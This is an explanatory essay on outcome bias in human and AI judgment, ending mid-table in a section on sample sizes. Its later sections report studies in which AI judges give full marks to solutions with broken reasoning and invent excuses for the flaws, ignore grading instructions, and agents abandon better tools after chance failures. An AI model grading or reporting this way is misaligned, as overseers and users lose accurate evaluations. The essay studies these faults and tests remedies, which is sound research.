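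Doctors do not always respond to results this way. In a survey based on malpractice cases, primary care physicians said whether the patient should have seen a specialist. Their answers varied substantially with the patient's symptoms but barely with the outcome. This may be partly because the question asked what the doctor should have done rather than how good the care was.

Experience may also reduce outcome bias. In *Individual Differences, Expertise and Outcome Bias in Medical Decision Making*, Liaw, Welsh and colleagues (2019) surveyed 181 doctors and medical students in the United States. Some questions described a friend who turns down a certain $10 to bet on a coin flip. The prize made the bet good, neutral or bad on average. Overall, 86 participants rated the winning bets higher than the losing ones, 86 showed no difference, and 9 rated the losing bets higher. On a scale that ran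 to 12, the average bias was 1.8 for medical students and 0.6 for attending physicians, the most senior group.

These questions have flaws, and the first two would make the bias look larger than it was. The winning version of the good bet offered $40 and the losing version $35, an error that Liaw and colleagues acknowledge. They also did not say that the coin was fair, so participants could have taken a loss as a hint that it was not. The medical questions are weaker because each result belonged to a different patient and operation. A successful pacemaker operation and an abdominal skin removal that led to complications may deserve different ratings regardless of their results. On these questions, 86 participants again showed the bias, but 43 showed the opposite.

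Liaw and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the effect of seniority. Senior doctors may have learned to separate decisions from results, or they may simply be surer of their first opinion and so harder to sway, whether or not that opinion was right. In the paper's statistical models, older participants showed more bias than younger ones of the same rank, although its conclusion says the reverse. The age data are also doubtful, because an implausible number of students gave their age as 56 or over.

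### Coaches after narrow games

Participants in these studies had nothing to lose by rating badly. Professional coaches have something to lose, and they judge their own decisions every week. Lefgren and colleagues (2011) examined how often teams passed the ball instead of running with it in 5,661 American football games over 25 seasons. They compared narrow wins with narrow losses. Winning by one point and losing by one point are almost the same performance, so a coach should draw almost the same conclusion from either.

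They describe the bias with a small change to Bayes' rule. A biased coach updates on the score as the rule requires, but then multiplies the odds that his strategy is the right one by an extra factor after a win, or divides them by it after a loss:

odds after the game = odds before the game × likelihood ratio × extra factor (after a win)

odds after the game = odds before the game × likelihood ratio ÷ extra factor (after a loss)

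If the extra factor is 1, there is no bias. Suppose it is 3, the coach starts out 50% sure of his strategy, and a one-point margin is not evidence for either strategy. He is then 75% sure after a one-point win and 25% sure after a one-point loss. A factor of 3 also fits the evaluator who dropped from 50% to 20% after hearing that one back-pain patient had not recovered. The justified likelihood ratio was 0.75, and dividing it by 3 gives odds of 1 to 4, or 20%.

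The model predicts a sudden jump in strategy changes at the line between winning and losing, whereas an unbiased coach would respond smoothly to the score. Consistent with this, Lefgren and colleagues found that coaches changed their offensive strategy more after narrow losses than after narrow wins, even when they had expected to lose and even when the defence was at fault.

The published version of the paper, also called *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, reports the same pattern among professional basketball coaches. According to BYU News' *moral victories might spare you losing again*, coaches changed their starting lineup after a quarter of narrow wins and a third of narrow losses, and the hasty changes tended to backfire. Those figures make a change about 33% more likely after a narrow loss, but Behavioral Scientist's *The Blame Game*, in which one of the economists describes the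 work, puts the increase at 17%. The size of the effect is therefore less certain than its direction. *Replication*, by Meier, Flepp and Franck, later confirmed that the rate of lineup changes jumps between narrow wins and narrow losses.

Free throws in basketball are an even cleaner test, because the other team's players take them unopposed. Dawn's *Sometimes you win, sometimes you lose* (2014) reports that a coach was half a percentage point more likely to change his lineup if the opponents had made 80% of their free throws instead of 70%. The effect is tiny, but it is still hard to justify because a coach has no influence over those shots.

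A coach may also change the lineup after a loss even though he still thinks his strategy was sound. Lefgren and colleagues cite evidence that football teams fire coaches for results outside their control, and a coach who knows this has good reason to be seen doing something. In that case the owners would be biased, and the coach would be responding sensibly to their bias.

That explanation does not work for people with no employer to placate. Lefgren and colleagues describe an experiment by Ratner and Herbst in which students chose between two investments, one with a clearly higher expected return. Most chose that one. The students then saw how their investment had done and could choose again. Of those who had chosen the better investment, 2% switched after a good result and 23% switched after a bad one.

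## How people treat AI advisers after bad results

A student who drops the better investment after one bad result loses some money, but dropping a better adviser may lead to losses on every later decision. Whether that reaction is a mistake depends on why the result was bad.

A bad result can come from faulty advice or from bad luck after sound advice. Many experiments show participants only the gap between the adviser's prediction and what happened, which could have either cause. To demonstrate outcome bias, an experiment has to vary the result while keeping the quality of the advice the same.

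### Abandoning an algorithm that misses

The best-known finding comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five studies with statistical models. In one, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers. They read a few facts about each applicant, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted the student's success as a percentile among classmates. A model made the same predictions from the same facts. Some participants first saw how 15 of the model's predictions had turned out, some saw how 15 of their own had, some saw both and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own predictions or the model's, at $1 for each of ten predictions that came within 5 percentiles.

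Choosing the model would have earned people $1.78 on average, against $1.38 for relying on their own predictions. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even if they had watched it beat them. Average confidence in the model, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.04 among people who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing their own errors did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves. A later study with 354 people found the same effect when the choice was between the model and a stranger, so pride alone does not explain the preference for humans.

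Many of the misses that Dietvorst and colleagues call the model's mistakes were probably bad luck. The correlation between its predictions and the students' actual success was 0.53, so it accounted for about 28% of the variation. Some of the rest must have depended on things that no application could show, such as whom a student would meet on the course. In the paper's opening example, a GPS device may likewise have been right to suggest a detour around traffic, even though the driver arrived 20 minutes late because the traffic was lighter than it had seemed.

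Some loss of confidence was reasonable. Participants had heard that "thoughtful analysts" built the model, and then saw it miss by about 23 percentiles on average. If the students' percentiles were evenly spread, guessing 50 for every student would miss by 25. But people's own predictions missed by about 27, so participants who had seen both records had no good reason to prefer their own. The studies show people choosing the less accurate forecaster and forgiving humans more readily than algorithms. They do not demonstrate outcome bias, because they mainly compare people who saw results with people who did not, rather than people who saw good results with people who saw bad ones.

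### Whether trust comes back

Dietvorst's participants chose an adviser once, but people usually consult a chatbot repeatedly. In *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023) asked 87 people to manage flood protection over ten rounds. In each round, participants predicted a river's water level, saw an adviser's forecast, and could then revise their prediction. They lost money for every centimetre of error. Half thought the adviser was an algorithm and half thought it was a human expert, but both groups saw the same forecasts. The researchers made the first forecast so wrong that anyone who followed it lost 30% of their starting tokens, but the other nine forecasts were good.

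The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (distance from first forecast to final forecast) ÷ (distance from first forecast to the adviser's forecast)

Someone who first predicts 200 centimetres, sees a forecast of 300 and settles on 240 has given the advice a weight of 0.4. From the first round to the second, the weight changed by about the same amount for the algorithm as for the expert, so people did not penalise the algorithm more than the expert for its bad start. From the second round to the tenth, the weight on the algorithm's advice rose by about 0.3 more than the weight on the expert's.

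The study is small, and its second result is only just significant, and only when the analysis takes people's initial expectations into account. The design also made recovery easy. Each forecast came with the adviser's average error over the previous 34 periods, so participants could see that the first miss was unusual. People rarely have such a record for a chatbot. Because everyone saw the same bad forecast first, the study compares how people forgive algorithms and experts but doesn't show how they would have reacted to a lucky first forecast.

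Other work suggests that people rely less on an AI adviser right after a bad result, even when its good record increases their reliance over time. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), participants made a series of predictions with help from an AI adviser that was, on average, more accurate than they were. Learning the true answer after each prediction increased their reliance on the AI overall. But when following it had made a prediction worse, they relied on it less in the next round. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) lists outcome bias among the biases that may influence how people adjust their trust in automation from moment to moment. The drop after one bad round is consistent with outcome bias, but also with a small, sensible correction by people still learning how good the AI was.

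Ignoring results altogether would be worse than judging advice by them. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes four experiments in which people answered questions after talking to an AI model. When participants weren't told the right answers, a model that had always been wrong persuaded them as well as one that had always been right. They learned to discount the bad adviser only when they received explicit feedback. That feedback exposed real errors, because the model was arguing for false claims. Someone who asks a chatbot about a career move may never get feedback that clear, only a result that depends partly on luck.

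### Regret after following or rejecting advice

When a decision goes badly, people may blame themselves for listening to an adviser or for not listening. In *AI Advisor or Human Expert?*, Stachowicz and Idzikowska gave 212 people in Poland three stories about buying airline tickets, buying a winter jacket and investing in shares. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human expert, and the main character either followed or rejected the advice. All the stories ended badly. In the airline story, the adviser suggested waiting to buy, and the price rose if the character waited but fell if the character bought at once.

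Regret averaged about 4 out of 5 whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert, and whether the character had followed it or not. Participants were somewhat more willing to use the expert again than the algorithm (3.00 against 2.71 on a five-point scale), but following bad advice did not significantly widen that gap. These findings do not support the idea that people punish algorithms more than experts for the same failure. The researchers acknowledge that their measures of regret and disappointment were unreliable, so small differences in those emotions could have gone unnoticed.

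Whether the advice turned out to be right had the largest effect. Willingness to use the adviser again averaged 3.75 when the character had rejected advice that proved right, and 1.95 when the character had followed advice that proved wrong. This is close to a test of outcome bias, because in the airline story the adviser made the same recommendation both times and only the later price differed.

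The study has two limitations. First, the advice always failed when a character followed it and always succeeded when a character rejected it, so the study cannot separate the effect of the result from the effect of having followed the advice, as Stachowicz and Idzikowska themselves point out. Adding stories with the opposite pairings would fix this. Second, participants did not know how often the adviser was right, so a miss was reasonable evidence about its skill. In the back-pain example, where the two success rates were 70% and 60%, one result justified only a small change in confidence. A gap of 1.8 points on a five-point scale looks much larger than that, but the scale measured willingness rather than probability, and participants may have thought that advisers' success rates differ far more than in this example.

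### Who gets the blame when AI was involved

Blame is also complicated because a person usually decides whether to act on the AI's recommendation. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. Half of them sided with the patient when an AI system had missed it too, and more did when the AI had found it. AZmed, a company that sells AI for radiology, puts the second share at 73%. It reports a similar gap for a missed lung cancer, with 79% siding with the patient when the AI had found the cancer and 64% when it had not.

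The patient was harmed in every version, so the jurors were reacting to what the radiologist had known, not to a difference in luck. It is fair to count a warning from the AI, because the radiologist had it before deciding. If the AI also missed the bleed, that is some evidence that the bleed was hard to see.

Telling jurors how often the AI was wrong made them more lenient toward the radiologist. When the AI and the radiologist had both missed the bleed, the share of jurors siding with the patient fell from a half to a third once they learned how often the AI wrongly clears a scan. AZmed reports that when the AI had flagged the bleed, the share fell from 73% to 49% once jurors heard that half of its warnings were false alarms. This second group may have been too lenient. A warning that is right half the time is still a strong reason to look again, yet these jurors were about as lenient as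 those told that the AI had found nothing.

A second experiment by some of the same researchers kept the harm and the AI's warning constant. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes a case in which the AI correctly flagged a scan but the radiologist saw no bleeding, and the patient received a blood-thinning drug and suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's warning. In the other the radiologist also read it beforehand, without the AI. *When AI Flags a Brain Bleed and the Radiologist Disagrees, Jurors Notice* (2026) reports that, among 282 participants, nearly 75% found a breach of the duty of care after one reading and 53% after two.

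So people who know about a terrible result can still pay attention to how someone made the decision. The 53% who found against a radiologist who had looked twice are harder to interpret, because without a version in which the patient recovers, we can't tell how many of them were judging the brain damage rather than the reading.

Legal scholars have worried that officials will use algorithms to escape blame. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, tested this with a scenario in which a judge grants probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then kills a pedestrian. In a first study of about 2,800 Americans, the judge received 9% more blame after agreeing with an algorithm that recommended probation than after deciding alone, and 6% more after overruling one that recommended prison. Both effects were small and did not appear in a further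 sample. People blamed the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but they did not blame the judge any less. Ozer and colleagues cite research from Kentucky in which a lenient recommendation from an algorithm made lenient bail decisions about 50% more likely in marginal cases, perhaps because judges expected the algorithm to share the blame for any mistake, though the public seems unlikely to blame them less.

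In a 2026 study by Choi, Kim and colleagues, as described by Cambridge Judge Business School, people held a hospital more responsible for an injury, and were more likely to say they would take legal action, when AI was involved than when only a human doctor was. The effect was weaker when the doctor had worked closely with the AI and made an independent assessment. The study covers only injuries caused by medical management, so it doesn't measure how people assign blame when the patient's disease causes the harm.

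People can also blame a human more for a team's mistake when the teammate is an AI. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,800 people in four studies to imagine a bank employee whose team had made a harmful mistake with loan applications, such as discriminating against some applicants. Participants assigned the employee 7 to 14 more points of responsibility out of 100 when the teammate was an AI than when it was another person, even when they imagined themselves as the employee. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to a belief that AI has less autonomy, so the human was the one who could have acted differently.

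These findings are compatible with the hospital study, because a hospital is also a human institution that chose to use the AI. One of the bank studies is more relevant to outcomes because it varied how serious the harm was. With an AI teammate, the employee's responsibility averaged 65.6 after serious harm and 65.0 after minor harm. But the mistakes also differed, since the serious case involved falsified or irresponsible lending and the minor one a filing error. We therefore can't conclude from the similar scores that people ignore severity when the mistake is the same.

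### Experiments that vary only luck

Some research on AI uses the term outcome bias differently. In *Medical AI and human dignity*, Formosa, Rogers and colleagues (2022) varied whether a doctor or an AI made a medical decision and whether the decision was good or bad for the patient, for example whether the patient received a scarce ventilator. Participants preferred the favourable decisions, which the researchers call an outcome bias. But giving or refusing the ventilator is the decision itself, not a later result of chance, so a patient who resents being refused one isn't necessarily confusing bad luck with a bad decision.

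The closest design is probably that of *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?* (Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström, 2025), a preregistered experiment with 900 people. Participants saw identical sequences of successes and failures, attributed to an AI model, a human forecaster or a random device. A better record raised people's expectations most when they thought the forecaster was human. This seems to conflict with the finding that people learn more from an algorithm's misses than from a person's.

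It can be reasonable, however, to react differently to identical records. Past success is good evidence of a forecaster's skill when that skill is unknown, and weaker evidence when people think they already know it. If participants had firmer expectations of the AI, they were right to change their opinion of it less. Only the random device's record was pure luck, if participants knew its odds.

No published experiment seems to have given people the same AI advice, with known odds, and varied only the result. Such an experiment would not be hard to run. Participants would read a conversation in which a chatbot recommends exercises for back pain and correctly states that they work for 70% of people like this user. As in Baron and Hershey's gambles, a wheel would decide the ending, and 70 of its 100 segments would be marked as recovery. One group would read that the user recovered, one that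 he did not, and one would not learn the ending. Three more groups would read the same three versions with a doctor giving the advice.

Participants would then rate the advice and choose, with real money at stake, whether to rely on the same adviser for another decision with the same odds. Since they know the odds, a single result should not change their rating or their choice. Any difference in answers between good and bad endings would be outcome bias, and a larger difference for the chatbot than for the doctor would mean that people judge an AI more harshly for bad luck. Comparing these answers with those of the groups that did not learn the ending would show whether the difference came from credit after success or blame after failure.

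Another set of conversations could include a real error, such as the AI failing to ask about a recent fall, again with both endings. Comparing faulty advice that worked with sound advice that failed would show whether people abandon an AI adviser because of its errors or because of bad luck. Researchers would also have to ask participants what odds they believed, because someone who hears that the exercises failed may stop believing the 70% figure.

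## How AI judges are swayed by results

A language model could also rate the same conversations, each with a good and a bad ending. Developers already use language models as AI judges, which score the output of people or other models, mainly because human evaluation does not scale (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026, *Faithful or Fabricated?*). Doctors could read only a tiny share of the health advice that chatbots give. An AI judge could read far more, and either score each reply or choose the better of two replies to the same question.

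AI judges learn about results in ordinary ways. A user might return to a conversation and write that his back still hurts, which adds his complaint to the transcript. A hospital might ask a model to review the care of patients who died. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, may review its last attempt and write itself a note for next time.

### The same treatment with two endings

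The starkest figures come from older models. Jonathan Wang and Donald Redelmeier tested GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro on ten biases known to affect medical decisions. For each bias, they wrote a short case in two versions with the same clinical facts. The models played 500 clinicians who differed in specialty, experience, gender and location, and each clinician responded to both versions. According to Petrova's *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* (2025), in the hindsight case GPT-4 rated a treatment inappropriate in 85% of its answers when the patient did badly and in none when the patient did well. Wang and Redelmeier's study, published in *NEJM AI*, classifies this as hindsight bias. It is closer to outcome bias, because GPT-4 was rating the treatment rather than estimating how predictable the result had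 been.

As with the anesthesiologists' verdicts, the 85-point gap may come from a small change of opinion near the line between appropriate and inappropriate. One model simulated all 500 clinicians, and their characteristics made no significant difference to the biases, so a small shift in its opinion could have changed almost all of the answers at once.

Another of the ten cases required GPT-4 to work out the chance of disease from a screening result, which human clinicians often get wrong. GPT-4 was right 94% of the time when the disease was common and 93% when it was rare. So a model that can apply Bayes' rule when asked may still not apply it when a case ends badly. Gemini 1.0 Pro was also biased, but in a different pattern, and some of its biases ran in the opposite direction to human ones. A finding about one model is therefore weak evidence about another, and weaker still about models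 released three years later.

### Forecasts and reconstructions in newer models

Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested several models of 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at a low and a high reasoning setting, as well as two open models, gpt-oss-120b and the much smaller Qwen3-8B. The models were given 90 everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes, and gave the probability of each outcome in four ways. Jhang asked every question in a new session, so a model could not see its earlier answers. The table applies the four questions to the back-pain example, where the exercises work for 70% of people.

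| What the model is asked | What an unbiased model answers |
|---|---|
| How likely is he to recover? | 70% |
| He recovered. Set that aside and predict from the situation alone. | 70% |
| He recovered. What would you have predicted? (no instruction to set it aside) | 70% |
| He recovered. How likely is he to recover? | 100% |

Hindsight bias would push the second and third answers above the first. When Jhang told the models to set the result aside, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and both settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash gave answers slightly below their own forecasts. The upper ends of the statistical ranges for the average shift were all negative, from −0.3 percentage points for Flash on low to −2.4 for Flash on high. The models may have overcorrected, but they could also have seen the situations in training, since these come from a public dataset. Jhang adds that the question's wording or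 random variation in the forecasts could also explain the shift.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave answers 3.9 points higher without the instruction than with it, and Flash on high gave answers 0.9 points higher. Sonnet's answers with the instruction were below its forecasts, so its answers without it were at most about two points above the forecasts. Jhang had decided in advance that a shift of less than 5 points would be too small to matter.

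These results are reassuring about hindsight bias, but they are little evidence about outcome bias, because nobody in Jhang's questions had made a decision for a model to judge. The outcome was also given in a single sentence that the model could easily identify and ignore. Models do much worse with hospital records, which mix late findings with early ones. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) describes a test in which models made decisions at successive points in a patient's stay. When given the complete record, they explicitly relied on results that did not yet exist at the time of the decision in 51.2% of cases, ranging from 21.6% for the medical model HuatuoGPT-o1-7B to 83.9% for MedGemma-27B. This count depended on an AI judge, but the researchers had also labelled every piece of evidence with a random four-character code. A model that cited the code of a later test must have seen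 that test, and by this stricter measure the share was 52.8%.

### Notes that carry luck forward

Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, came closer to measuring outcome bias because he held the quality of the decision fixed and varied only the result. He invented 256 routine tasks, such as sending invoices or rebuilding a search index, each with two tools. In a log of the last 180 to 365 runs, one tool succeeded 80–93% of the time and the other 50–70%. In a scripted previous run, an agent chose either the better or the worse tool, and Nakayashiki assigned the run a success or a failure.

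A model then read this run and wrote a lesson for future use. A new session of the same model received the log, the previous run's result and the lesson, and named the tool it would use next. The log already contained all the information needed to choose. If a tool has succeeded in 270 of 300 runs, one more failure lowers its success rate from 90% to 89.7%, so it is still a better choice than a tool that works 60% of the time.

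Across 11 models and about 90,000 answers, the new sessions chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases when the better tool had failed by chance and they read the lesson written from that failure. The rate was 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson, and 0.2% when sessions read the same lesson after a reported success. Neither the failure nor the lesson therefore had more than a slight effect on its own.

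Some of these choices were defensible. In half the tasks the log did not state that failures were independent, so a recent failure could have been a sign that the tool was still broken. The lesson raised the rate of bad choices by about 18 percentage points in those tasks, and by about 4 points where the log said that every failure was a one-off. Only the 4 points are clearly errors. (Nakayashiki compared different tasks here, so the difference is descriptive.)

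A lucky success of the worse tool had almost no effect on the models' choices. They chose that tool in 0.4% of cases with the lesson from its success, against 0.3% with the irrelevant note. Like the students who dropped the better investment, the models sometimes left a good option after a bad result, but a good result on the poor option did not outweigh a long log showing it was worse.

The models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool in the conditions that measured the effect of a lesson written after a good decision. Qwen 3.8 Max chose it in 39% of cases after reading a lesson from a chance failure, and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 28%. In one lesson, Opus wrote that a single failure "does not show the selection was wrong".

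The experiment shows how a small bias can last, because an agent keeps its lesson in memory, while a person who rates advice too harshly after a bad result may forget about it. Nakayashiki tested one lesson read once, so it is unclear whether later successes would correct the error or further lessons would add to it.

### Right answers with broken reasoning

When AI judges grade reasoning, they similarly tend to overlook broken steps if the final answer is right. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) call this fallacy oversight in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*. Their example is the claim that 3.8 is greater than 3.11 because it has fewer digits. The conclusion is true, but the same argument would make 3.1 greater than 3.88.

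Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) tested for this fault in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, using maths problems with known solutions. They introduced a flaw into each solution but kept its final answer. They removed an essential step from some solutions, shuffled the steps in others, and made others circular, so that they merely asserted the answer. For a fourth group, they deleted a fact from the question, so that the solution relied on a number the question no longer gave. Six models, including GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then graded the solutions from 0 to 3, with 3 reserved for flawless solutions.

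All six models solved at least 94.7% of the original problems. They gave the right kind of grade to at least 91.9% of solutions with a right answer and sound reasoning, and to at least 95.8% of solutions where both were wrong. When the answer was right but the reasoning was broken, accuracy fell to 78.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the six, and to 47.9% for GPT 5.4, which gave full marks to about half of these solutions. Process reward models, which developers train to check reasoning step by step, failed similarly.

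Sun and colleagues also tested 195 people, who solved 80.8% of the problems and caught 74.5% of the spoiled solutions. That gap is about 6 points, compared with nearly 50 for GPT 5.4. The comparison somewhat overstates people's advantage, because their problems all came from an easier set, on which the models also graded better. People were close to chance on solutions with a missing step.

Some of the models' lenient grades are open to debate. One problem is about a man watching a 52-hour show over several days, and the spoiled solution has all the right sums in the wrong order. GPT 5.4 recalculated every figure, remarked that the order was "not ideal" and gave full marks. A teacher might do the same, but shuffled reasoning counted as flawed under the instructions, so the model was at least not following them. Full marks are much harder to defend for a solution that uses a number not given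 in the question.

To find out why this happens, Sun and colleagues looked at the reasoning that the models wrote before grading. The models often solved the problem themselves, saw that their answer matched the one they were grading, and then either missed the flaw or made up an excuse for it. The excuses disappeared when the final answer was wrong. However, written reasoning doesn't reliably show how a model reached its verdict. Another model also sorted the reasoning, and it agreed with the researchers on 80% of a sample of 20.

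The researchers therefore looked inside three smaller open models. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text), to predict whether a solution's reasoning was valid. For gpt-oss-20b, the probe was right about 89% of the time on solutions that the model had graded correctly, but it did worse than chance on the spoiled solutions that had fooled the model. As the model worked through one of these, the probe's estimate of the probability that the reasoning was valid rose from about 50% to over 80% just before the verdict.

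In the last test, Sun and colleagues swapped the model's internal representation of the answer. They took spoiled solutions that a model had accepted and added 1 to the final answer, so that a correct 19, for example, became 20. They ran the model on the altered text and saved its activations at the position of the answer. Then they ran it on the original text and replaced the activations at that position with the saved ones. The text still had the right answer, but the model processed it as though it were wrong. In all three models, more than half of the verdicts changed. Replacing the activations in only one layer of gpt-oss-20b changed 14.2% of its verdicts.

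A sound judge would also reject a solution with a wrong answer, so a changed verdict is not itself a mistake. The evidence of bias is that the reasoning was flawed from the start, but the model objected only once the answer seemed wrong. After the swap, its written reasoning also followed the steps more often and rejected the flaws more strictly. This test is good evidence of what causes the bias in small models, but only the companies that own frontier models can run it on those models.

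### Why a right answer is stronger evidence than a good result

A right answer to a maths problem is much better evidence of sound working than a good result is of good advice. Suppose sound working reaches the right answer 98% of the time and flawed working 5% of the time. The likelihood ratio is about 20, so a right answer raises the probability that the working was sound from 50% to 95%. In the back-pain example, one patient's recovery raised the probability that the adviser was the better one only to 54%. A judge who marks ordinary homework by the answer alone will rarely be far wrong.

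Sun and colleagues designed their set of solutions to remove this advantage. Every spoiled solution had a right answer, so the likelihood ratio was 1 and a judge could not learn anything about the reasoning from the answer. Their scores measure how models grade when the shortcut fails, but not how often it fails in practice.

Outcome bias also differs from overlooking a broken step in a maths solution. The answer to a maths problem is part of the student's work, so a correct one deserves some credit, and the judge's mistake is to miss an error elsewhere in that work. A patient's recovery is not part of the advice, so a judge with outcome bias gives credit or blame for something outside the work it is assessing.

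An AI judge can approve badly reasoned advice because the answer is correct or because things turned out well. Suppose a chatbot calculates a child's dose of medicine from the wrong weight, then makes an arithmetic slip that happens to cancel the error. The dose is correct, and the child gets better. A judge that checks the dose against the right figure will find nothing wrong, and a judge that knows the child recovered has one more reason to approve. But the next child may get a dangerous dose, because the chatbot got this one right only by luck.

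### Which remedies work

The simplest remedy is to tell the judge not to rely on the result, as Jhang did. Nakayashiki tried a fuller version, adding three sentences to the instruction for writing lessons. The model was to judge the decision only on what was known beforehand, not to treat one outcome as evidence by itself, and to recommend a change only if the decision had been unsound. A second remedy replaced the separate instructions for successes and failures with one neutral instruction and allowed the model to report that nothing needed to change. The table gives the percentage of cases in which models chose the worse tool after the better one failed by chance.

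| Model | Ordinary instruction | With the three added sentences | One neutral instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1 | 33.1 | 6.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7 | 16.0 | 3.1 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9 | 18.4 | 15.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5 | 10.5 | 0.4 |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5 | 2.0 | 6.3 |
| Average of all 11 models | 11.6 | 7.5 | 3.1 |

The neutral instruction did better on average, perhaps because the ordinary instruction for failures asked for "recovery procedures", which implied that something needed fixing. Nakayashiki doesn't claim to know the reason, and the neutral instruction changed two things at once. Neither remedy helped Mistral Large 4, so a developer would have to test a remedy on the model that will do the judging. Both remedies could also do harm where failures are informative. In Nakayashiki's tasks the better tool was never really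 broken, so he could not see whether a model with these instructions would be too slow to drop a broken tool.

Asking models for several estimates instead of one was unreliable, though it can improve people's guesses. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates, Gemini 3.8 Flash on high moved its reconstructions 4.5 points towards the result. When gpt-oss-120b knew the result and was supposed to use it, the method left its answers about 10 points further from certainty than when it gave a single figure.

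Letting a judge reason before its verdict reduces some biases. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) reports that models in a "thinking" mode were less swayed by the order or length of answers, or by claims that most people preferred one. But the judges Sun and colleagues tested were also reasoning models, and they wrote more when grading spoiled solutions than when solving the problems, using some of that reasoning to excuse the flaws.

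Tapwal and colleagues propose locking in the judge's evidence before it can form a preference. The judge first writes notes on each candidate under set criteria, citing passages from the text. It can't edit the notes, and must derive its scores and then its ranking from them alone. The researchers tested this method on 1,000 summaries, some with false labels about whether a language model had written them. Judges using ordinary methods shifted their rankings and explanations towards the labels, and judges using locked notes did so markedly less. The labels didn't describe results, so the method remains untested against outcome bias. It would be easy to adapt, since a judge could write its notes on advice before learning what happened to the user.

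Better training may help judges that overlook broken reasoning. Developers usually train a judge on its results, rewarding it for reaching the correct verdict. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) find that this produces judges that are right for the wrong reasons. Under the usual training, the judges' reasoning came to match human judgment less closely. When the researchers also rewarded judges for reasoning that matched human judgment, the decline reversed, and accuracy rose to 87.1% and 82% on two standard tests of judges, about 5% better on average than with training on verdicts alone.

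The most direct protection against outcome bias is not to give the judge the result. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way for a model that already has biasing information to consult a copy of itself that doesn't. The work concerned discrimination and sycophancy rather than results, but the distinction between ignoring information and never having it applies equally. (A judge without the result can still err in other ways, as when one ranked fluent over-prescribing above better decisions in *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026).)

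Hiding the result is harder when the model learned it in training. A model rating a pension recommendation from September 2008 already knows what shares did next. *HindsightBench* (2026) cites evidence that models keep this advantage even when researchers remove company names, and that AI trading agents' risk-adjusted returns fall by half once the test period passes the end of their training data. It also offers a test, run on 15 models, of whether a model uses such knowledge and where that knowledge ends. An AI judge can be blind to the result only for advice whose consequences came after that point.

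## How many cases it takes to average out luck

One patient's result is weak evidence about the quality of the advice, but evaluators can collect results from many patients. Good and bad luck then tend to cancel out, and the observed success rates of advice A and advice B settle near their true values of 70% and 60%.

Suppose an evaluator gives advice A to ten patients and advice B, which is worse, to ten others, then counts the recoveries. A produces more recoveries in 59.5% of such comparisons, the two tie in 16.6%, and B produces more in 23.9%. With 100 patients each, A produces more about 92% of the time and B about 6%.

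Someone who has to choose can go with whichever is ahead, but a developer who wants to claim that A is better must show that luck alone is unlikely to explain the lead. With 100 patients each, A's lead would pass the usual test for this in only about a third of studies.

### Comparing two success rates

The number of people needed depends on how much an observed success rate varies by chance. If each recovery counts as 1 and each failure as 0, and the true success rate is p, the variance of one result (its average squared distance from the mean) is p(1 − p), which is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for advice A. For advice B, with success rate q, it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Averaging over n people divides each variance by n, and the variance of the gap between two separate groups is the sum of their variances. The square root of that sum is the standard error, the typical distance between the gap a study observes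 and the true gap. With 100 people in each group it is √(0.45 ÷ 100), or 6.7 percentage points, so when the true gap is 10 points, a study will often observe a gap near 3 or 17.

Researchers usually call a gap significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the two pieces of advice were equally good, luck would produce a gap that large, in one direction or the other, in only 5% of studies. Researchers also want a good chance of passing this test when a real gap exists. That chance is the study's power, and the usual target is 80%. In 80% of studies, the observed gap is no more than 0.84 standard errors below the true one. The true gap must therefore be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors wide. Setting p − q equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives:

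n per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)²

For advice A and B, this is 7.85 × 0.45 ÷ 0.01, or 354 people in each group, rounded up. The targets are conventions, and a researcher who wanted 90% power would replace 0.84 with 1.28 and need 473 people in each group. Researchers don't know p and q before the study, so they use the smallest gap they would care about.

| True rates | Gap | People needed in each group |
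|---|---|---|
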